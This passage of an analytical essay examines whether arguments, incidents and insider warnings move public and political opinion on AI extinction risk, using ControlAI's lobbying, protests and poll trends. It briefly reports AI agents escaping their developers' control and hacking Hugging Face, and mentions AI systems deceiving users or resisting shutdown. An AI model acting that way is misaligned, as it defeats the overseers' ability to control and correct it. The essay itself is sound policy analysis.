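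Advocates can mislead people even with true statements. The guide recommends telling people that Hinton puts the chance of everyone dying above 50 per cent. Hinton has said that this is roughly his own impression, but that he lowers it to 10 to 20 per cent to account for other experts' opinions. People who hear only the first number will be more worried, and will have reason to feel misled when they learn the second.

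## Have most people heard the case at all?

The tone, speaker and certainty of an argument matter only to people who hear it. Gabriel Alfour devised the strategy of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In February 2026 he wrote that most laypeople and policymakers had never heard of superintelligence, the risk of extinction from it, or what it would take to stop anyone from building it. He complained that most AI policy organisations nevertheless act as if persuasion were the obstacle, so they worry about looking respectable and staying inside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can support without seeming extreme.

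Alfour divides campaigning into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, getting them to care, and getting them to act. To get attention, ControlAI advertises to the public and sends cold emails to politicians, whom it then briefs in person. Suppose 10 people in 100 hear the argument and half of them come to care. Doubling the audience would then add five supporters, as many as persuading the other five listeners would, and it is probably easier.

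His main evidence comes from the British Parliament. He says that before the campaign began, experts warned that politicians could not handle hearing about extinction or binding regulation, and some advised ControlAI to talk about "downside risks" or current issues instead. ControlAI talked about extinction anyway. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

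### What 125 signatures show

The number of supporters had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" on 30 July. ControlAI claims only "over 100" supporters, and says it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

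Some of the 125 lawmakers who signed did so by email or before their meeting started, so dividing 125 by the 160 meetings overstates the share who signed after a briefing, at nearly four in five. Among those who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, about 48.5 per cent signed. At that rate, 160 meetings would have produced only about 78 signatures, so roughly a third or more of the total probably came some other way.

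Nearly half is still an impressive success rate for an organisation that started with no parliamentary contacts. But politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are presumably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. The 46 or so MPs who had signed by May made up about 7 per cent of the Commons.

The statement they signed, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, is fairly mild. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It praises specialised AI for benefiting science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems, but doesn't ask for a ban. An MP who put the risk of extinction at one in a thousand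 could sign this honestly, because the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said.

The signatures do show that the experts who advised caution were wrong about what politicians would sign. A ControlAI adviser recalls in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that the first staffers and MPs to see the statement all predicted nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator in the world, US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI.

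The adviser also goes too far in treating a public signature as proof that a lawmaker understands and cares about the issue. People sign things for friends, or because the request seems harmless. The lawmakers' surprise is better evidence for Alfour's claim. Many were astonished to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down, and that even leading experts don't know how to prevent such behaviour. They must have heard of AI, and many had probably heard that it might be dangerous, but they had missed a central part of the argument.

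### From a statement to a ban

Some signatories went much further. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Three days later, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek a global treaty. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Stan names five of the signatories, four of whom had already signed ControlAI's milder statement.

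That fits ControlAI's view of a signature as a first step. But the Hugging Face incident had happened that summer, and some of these politicians might have demanded a ban without meeting an adviser. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's backing.

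ControlAI's adviser expects support to grow faster as lawmakers start to learn about the issue from one another. So far growth has slowed, from about eight new supporters a month up to February 2026 to about five a month from then until May. This may be because the campaign's staff had turned to arguing for a ban, or because they had already met the most receptive politicians.

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others to judge whether 125 was a lot. Both disclose that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, had won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI had won the support of 94 a year, with about three people briefing politicians. It did less well among MPs alone, winning about 35 a year. The People's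 Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, though it began with a sympathetic press and 61 per cent of the public on its side.

The most successful of the eight was Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005. It got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and within 18 months the government had announced a climate bill, which became law in 2008. ControlAI's mailing list also has about 200,000 subscribers, but only a quarter of them are British. Those 50,000 or so have sent just over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. So at least four-fifths of the British subscribers have never used the list to write to a politician, although they have heard of the danger and were interested enough to give their email address.

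### How many members of the public have heard it?

Barten thinks the case has already reached many people. Some interviews and posts have had millions of views, which he takes as a sign that they have reached beyond the people who already agree. He also points out that almost all media covered the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023, and that Hinton made the news just by raising his estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent.

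Even an interview with 5 million views, each from a different American adult, would have reached only about 2 per cent of them. The real share would be smaller, because some viewers live elsewhere, some watch twice and some leave after a minute. Press coverage reaches more people, but they usually learn less from it, since a headline that a famous scientist fears extinction doesn't include his reasons. Coverage also rises and falls. Wilson thought the subject had mostly dropped out of the major media in the couple of years after its peak in 2023.

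Trippenbach and colleagues report that very few people search Google for "AI extinction". They argue from this that the message doesn't interest people, but it could also mean that people haven't come across it. Searches are a poor measure of both interest and exposure. Joan, the bus dispatcher, listened to Hinton on the radio for an hour and had no need to look him up. Someone who saw the same claim on a poster and thought it absurd wouldn't have searched either.

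Polls have measured awareness only indirectly, mostly by asking people to name the likeliest causes of human extinction and counting those who mention AI. In early surveys about one person in ten did, though the Existential Risk Observatory has since put awareness in the United States at 34 per cent. This question misses people who know the argument but might name other dangers first, and it counts people who know the idea only from *The Terminator*. A better survey would ask whether people had heard that AI might end humanity, and then why someone might think so. By late 2026, after the warnings of that September, most Americans could probably answer yes to the first question, but far fewer could answer the second.

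So Alfour is probably right that most people haven't heard the case, if that means the reasons for it, but most have probably heard the conclusion. Hearing the reasons might not make them treat the issue as a priority, since nearly all the voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues. Those voters had already said they believed what an advocate would be trying to convince them of.

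Alfour could reply that these voters have not heard the last part of the case, about how to prevent superintelligence. One parliamentarian interrupted ControlAI's adviser halfway through a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." The adviser now brings up next steps much earlier. If many voters feel the same way, advertisements that explain the danger without proposing anything would reach more people but do little to change how they rank issues.

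### Three researchers for every advocate

Few people work full-time on spreading the case. ControlAI's adviser cites a May 2025 estimate that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The estimate came from someone whose own advocacy group was running out of money. He counted about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, leaving out his group's ten employees, everyone working on technical safety, and organisations based abroad. He thought the ratio should be reversed, because research papers do not change AI companies' incentives unless somebody takes them to the people in power.

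Fifty-six people are too few to talk with 260 million adults, but they could easily talk to Congress. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time ControlAI staff briefed 18 members of Congress and people in more than 90 congressional offices, or about 100 offices per person per year. At that pace, five or six people could brief all 535 offices in a year, although the last hundred would surely be harder to reach. If members of Congress had not heard about extinction by 2025, a shortage of advocates was probably not the main reason, and many of them may have been talking to Congress about something else.

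Low public awareness would fit the movement's history. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Social Change Lab's judgement that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Insiders did get results. Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, Britain set up an institute to test the most advanced models, and the European Union passed its AI Act with testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had wanted. But Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law. Governments can more easily reverse a policy when few voters know it exists.

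### Three hundred marchers and a data centre

PauseAI tries to organise the public directly, but it has very little money. Its British branch spends about £100,000 a year. The London march of February 2026 drew about 300 people and was, according to its organisers, the largest protest anywhere to focus on the dangers of AI. PauseAI and Pull the Plug each brought about half the marchers, so perhaps 150 came with PauseAI, the group that campaigns against extinction. PauseAI's organisers say that attendance at their British protests has doubled roughly every seven months. If that continued, attendance would reach a million in just under seven years, but the trend rests on only a handful of protests, and the latest figure includes Pull the Plug's supporters.

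Turnout is also a weak measure of how many people have heard the case. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". PauseAI's British branch leaves mass publicity to other groups, preferring to organise people who are already worried.

Campaigns against data centres have achieved far more. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Americans voted on roughly 45 local data-centre measures in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. A petition against a planned centre in a small Pennsylvania town reportedly gathered more than 1,800 signatures, six times the number of marchers in London, and the project was abandoned. Some writers conclude that electricity bills and noise motivate people but extinction does not.

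These campaigns differ in much more than their message. If a company wanted to build a data centre beside Joan's bus depot, the council would put up a notice, the local paper would cover the plan and her colleagues would talk about it over lunch. A volunteer with a few thousand leaflets could reach every household affected. Joan would know which councillors would vote and when, and she could sign a petition in ten seconds, whereas a march takes most of a Saturday. Above all, the company needs permission to build, whereas in most countries nobody needs permission to develop superintelligence. Its opponents first have to get a power to refuse permission created, and then persuade someone to use it.

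Winning is also easier to define in a campaign against a data centre. Residents who defeat one keep their view and their quiet nights even if the company builds it elsewhere, but people in a country that stopped developing superintelligence could still be killed by a system built in another country. A fairer test of the extinction message would give it similar advantages, such as a vote by a named committee on a known date, and measure how many people turned up.

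Transformer describes disruptive protest as another cheap way to reach people. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to campaign for home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the group with making insulation a far more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. But disruption could damage a movement that the public barely knows, because many people would first hear of the movement through the disruption.

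### Money on the other side

Advocates also face well-funded opponents. In August 2025 a group of super PACs called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who share its pro-AI agenda and oppose those who don't. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Later reports put its total at $125 million. The adviser in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* cites up to $200 million, but that figure covers two super PACs and probably includes Leading the Future's money. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI.

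In Britain, the imbalance is mostly in access to ministers. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Comparing ControlAI with the industry is somewhat unfair, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers, and ministers would meet large employers about AI even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

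This spending can't explain why the public hadn't heard the case before August 2025, since Leading the Future did not exist then. It also targets candidates rather than voters' beliefs about superintelligence. It could still discourage politicians who have heard the case from repeating it, because a member of Congress who does risks facing a well-funded opponent at the next election.

Even so, the money did not keep AI out of the 2026 midterms. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guessed that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the vote against the Republicans, though he works for an organisation that has long urged people to take the risk seriously. After Democrats won both chambers, the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI, a new federal department to regulate it and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bills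 by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause the training of AI systems that use more than a set amount of computing power, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. Wiblin expects the president to veto any strong bill like these, so it would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

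## Do incidents and insiders persuade better than arguments?

Between July and September 2026, Americans could read about AI agents escaping their makers' control, something advocates could previously only imagine. They then heard warnings from people building such systems. If earlier arguments had failed because listeners wanted proof, or wanted to hear from someone with inside knowledge, these events should have changed many minds.

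In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked into Hugging Face, and at first neither company knew. On 28 July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to SmarterArticles.

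This was an uncontrolled test, because no comparable group of Americans missed the news, and the midterm campaign and the fights over data centres coincided with it. Measuring a change in opinion requires at least the same question from the same pollster before and after, and Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. SmarterArticles says belief in the danger "rose on cue" in September, but the earlier figure it gives, YouGov's 53 per cent from October 2025, came from a question worded differently from the one behind Public First's 63 per cent. The difference in wording could account for the whole ten-point gap.

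### Three points in a month

Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans since March 2026 what effect AI is having on society. The Straits Times reports that 39 per cent said it was negative in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. That was the highest share so far, up from 36 per cent in August.

The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the change may seem to be just large enough to count. But that margin applies to a single poll, and a comparison of two polls contains the errors of both. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had the same number, the standard error of the difference was

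√(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 points. To pass the usual test, a change has to be 1.96 times as large as its standard error, which here means about 3.8 points. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, and this makes the results a little less precise. For a Reuters poll a year earlier, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives a design effect, the measure of that loss, of 1.11. A similar value here would raise the threshold to nearly 4 points.

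The 3-point rise between the two Reuters/Ipsos polls is within sampling error. If opinion had not changed, two polls like these would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight. Each poll would have needed roughly 2,200 people for a 3-point change to exceed sampling error. The record high adds little evidence of a real rise, because if Reuters and Ipsos had asked every month and opinion had stayed flat, the last of seven readings would still be the highest one time in seven.

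The rise may still be real, since the figures are consistent with anything from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. But it is no evidence about the effect of the Hugging Face incident, which happened before the August poll. It is also little evidence about concern over extinction, because people can think AI is bad for society for other reasons, such as noise from a nearby data centre.

In the same September poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People exaggerate how much news they follow, and in 2009 the political scientist Markus Prior found that surveys overstated the audience for American network news about threefold. But even a third of 69 per cent would be around 60 million adults, far more than any advocate's interview has reached. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.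 Without an earlier poll on the same question, nobody can tell how many of the 55 per cent already thought so in June.

### Fourteen months without a change

A larger poll soon afterwards included a question closer to extinction. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, from 30 September to 5 October. Sixty-two per cent of the voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. That was roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Samples of this size would very probably have shown a 5-point rise.

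Comparing these figures can wrongly suggest a rise. Government Technology gives the August 2025 figure as 58 per cent, but that was the share of all adults, including those not registered to vote. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) had already reported a similar level, with 61 per cent believing AI could threaten civilisation, though that question may have been worded differently.

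Opinion on a more concrete subject did change over the same 14 months. The share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike rose from 49 to 57 per cent. The war with Iran may have contributed more to that rise than anything an AI company did or said.

The events of 2026 may have had an effect even though the figure held steady at 62 per cent. Concern could have fallen in the spring and recovered by October. Trump also announced a voluntary safety agreement with six AI companies at about the time the October poll began, which may have reassured some people. And because the question only asks what AI *could* do, it can miss changes in how likely people think that is. Joan, the bus dispatcher, would have agreed in 2025, when she put the risk at 2 per cent, and would still agree if Hubinger had since persuaded her that it was 20 per cent.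 The insiders may have made worried people more worried without increasing the number of people who were worried.

### Trends since 2023

Other pollsters have repeated their questions for longer. YouGov first asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, the trade site MarketingProfs reports a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more. Pew Research Center and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) have series about AI in general, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has one about jobs.

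| What respondents said | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – | YouGov, MarketingProfs |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (July–August) | 51% (August) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) | Pew Research Center |
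| AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% | Gallup |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | – | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 41% (April), 47% (June) | – | YouGov |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | – | – | 56% (April) | 70% (March) | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The largest jump in Pew's series came before the table begins. In December 2022, 38 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited, and by the following summer 52 per cent were. Most of the newly worried seem to have come from the group that had felt both equally, which shrank from 46 to 36 per cent. ChatGPT had come out only two weeks before the December survey, and millions of people tried it before the next one. The open letter and the one-sentence statement also appeared between the surveys, and Pew's figures don't show how much of the rise was due to these warnings and how much to the product. The share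 of worried Americans has barely moved since, although Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that young adults have kept growing more worried.

YouGov's question about the human race is a better guide to the effect of insiders, because 2023 was much like 2026 without the hacking. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the statement about extinction. Concern was 46 per cent in April, 43 per cent in November and 36 per cent a year later. YouGov's polls show no lasting rise in concern after these warnings. However, the April figure may already have included some effect of the open letter, and concern could have risen briefly in June, between polls.

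Opinion began to turn against AI well before the summer of 2026. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose by 13 points, or about 2 a month, with no incident like Hugging Face to explain it. Gallup's measure of harm and Quinnipiac's measure of job fears also rose sharply before the September warnings. A rise of 3 points between August and September 2026 could therefore be part of the same trend. YouGov did report that month that Americans' concerns were "rising quickly", and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* noted growing worry in the week of the warnings. The insiders may have sped up a change that was already happening.

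The Seismic Foundation's researchers wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent in various polls, and Trippenbach and colleagues cited Seismic's own survey as one of them. Some advocates claim Seismic found that this concern had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, but Seismic carried out its survey only once, in June 2025, so any fall over two years must involve a figure from somebody else's poll.

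The supposed collapse almost certainly comes from comparing answers to different questions, which can easily produce a gap that large. In August 2025, 67 per cent of Americans told Ipsos that AI would have unpredictable consequences people could not control. Nine months earlier, 36 per cent had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The claim may not come from those two polls, but no repeated question shows anything like a halving. YouGov's figure was 43 per cent in both November 2023 and June 2025.

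### What a real example can do

There is good reason to expect an incident to persuade people whom an argument does not. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did. Disease killed roughly 15 times as many, but most deaths from heart disease don't make the news the way accidents do.

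The heuristic works only if people know the example, and most participants in Engagious's dial tests had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, which had happened only weeks earlier. Once they heard about it, the story worked with conservatives, although the executives' warnings had not. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between an incident and insiders' warnings. The incident was never likely to spread the way Adam Raine's story did, because a hacked company has no grieving family and produces no pictures.

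An example also makes people think of similar cases. The escape at Hugging Face was a break-in, and in October The Pulse of NH reported that more than twice as many Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems as saw a high risk of extinction. Ipsos had no earlier figures for either, so the incident may not be the cause. But a person who hears that AI agents broke into a company is more likely to worry about their bank account than about human extinction, so an advocate still has to explain how one could lead to the other.

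### Warnings that cost the speaker something

People tend to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues had students read an interview with a prosecutor or a convicted criminal, who argued for either stronger or weaker courts. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Similarly, Adam Berinsky later found that a Republican politician was the most effective person to correct the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels".

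The insiders of 2026 were not equally credible by this standard. Coxon gave up his job, while Hubinger kept his but said publicly that his employer had no plan for the most important part of its work. Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, which would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone and might even help it if rivals were catching up.

Critics suspect that such warnings are marketing, because saying a product might kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. About a quarter of Americans took that view in September. The suspicion is much more plausible for an executive who is raising money than for an employee who resigns. A warning can also be true even if the company issuing it profits from it.

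A better reason to discount the insiders is that they were sincere but had believed in the danger all along. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety, and Hubinger had written about it for years before he joined Anthropic. So an informed listener learns little from his estimate, but would learn a lot from a sceptic who changed sides. Hinton was closer to that in 2023, because he had previously thought AI smarter than people was decades away. Most people don't know these histories, and may take a headline like "Anthropic scientist fears extinction" for a discovery.

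The insiders did give dates, which outsiders mostly had not. Many people put off worrying because they think the danger is far away, but Hubinger spoke of the next decade. Coxon told the BBC that the worst case was two years away, or as little as six months to a year in a scenario with swarms of agents.

But short deadlines are risky. If nothing terrible has happened by the autumn of 2028, people may remember Coxon's worst case as a failed prediction, even though he never said it was the most likely outcome. False alarms have done harm elsewhere. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States that had recently had more false warnings, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter.

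### A message from both parties

Repetition makes a claim more believable. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues showed students a list of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true each time. When politicians across the political spectrum repeat a claim, people can also accept it without going against their own side.

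In September 2026, Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, on the right both called for federal action on AI. But Trump, who leads the Republican Party, took the opposite view. Asked on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that he was concerned about failing to "win AI".

In 2012 Robert Brulle and colleagues studied why Americans' concern about climate change rose and fell between 2002 and 2010. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on overall concern, and new scientific information had only a small one. Politicians' statements and votes mattered much more, as did the state of the economy. If concern about AI behaves similarly, an incident will move opinion mainly through what leaders say about it.

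The figures by political leaning fit this. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. The overall figure had hardly changed by June 2025, so much of the liberals' rise probably came later, though not necessarily after July 2026. In a mid-September Public First poll reported by The Blaze, 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters favoured a pause.

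Trump has not turned his voters against every safeguard, though. In the October Reuters poll, 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI, and a third said his administration had not taken the risks seriously enough or at all. Disagreeing with the president about regulation may be more comfortable for them because it doesn't require an opinion on extinction.

### Would a warning shot settle the matter?

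Some people who work on AI risk expect the public to stay unmoved until there is a "warning shot", an AI disaster big enough to frighten everyone and small enough to survive. Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument said in June 2026 that he was worried about what would make voters treat AI as a leading issue: "the answer to that question is a crisis". An escape of the kind that safety researchers had described for years happened a month later, and voters' belief that AI could endanger humankind ended up at the same level as the previous summer.

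People would still have to decide what an incident was evidence of even if it were bigger than the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody died. Joan thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that people lose control of superintelligence if it arrives. Suppose she believes that an escape like July's was 90 per cent likely to have happened by now if people are going to lose control, and 60 per cent likely if they aren't, since companies make careless mistakes in either case. Her estimate of losing control should then rise from 30 to 39 per cent (2.7 ÷ 6.9), and her overall estimate of extinction from 1.8 to about 2.3 per cent. Her reasoning would be sound, but so small a rise would dismay an advocate who had waited years for such an incident.

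Joan might also be reassured that people found the agents and stopped them, and conclude that they would do so again. The more completely people recover from a warning shot, the easier it is to draw this conclusion, even though a later system might be much harder to stop.

Frightening events can also deepen disagreement. In 2019 David Barney and Brian Schaffner found that after mass shootings, support for gun control rose among Democrats who lived nearby and fell among Republicans who did. The shooting seemed to confirm the explanation each group already had. By September 2026 Americans already had two explanations of AI's dangers, that companies are gambling with everybody's lives and that the warnings are a hoax that helps China.

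The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most encouraging precedent for people who hope a frightening incident will lead to action on AI. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. But they kept building the weapons, and the world's stockpile of warheads more than doubled by 1986. The crisis also frightened the few people who could act on it, so nobody had to persuade the public first. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when executives and legislators changed their positions much more visibly than voters did. Insiders can't explain all of that change, because Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

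Governments can also learn opposite lessons from the same disaster. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations, while Britain went ahead with plans to build more. An AI disaster that killed thousands of people would surely make AI a leading issue for a time. But voters could blame criminals, a foreign government or one reckless company, and demand remedies that would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.
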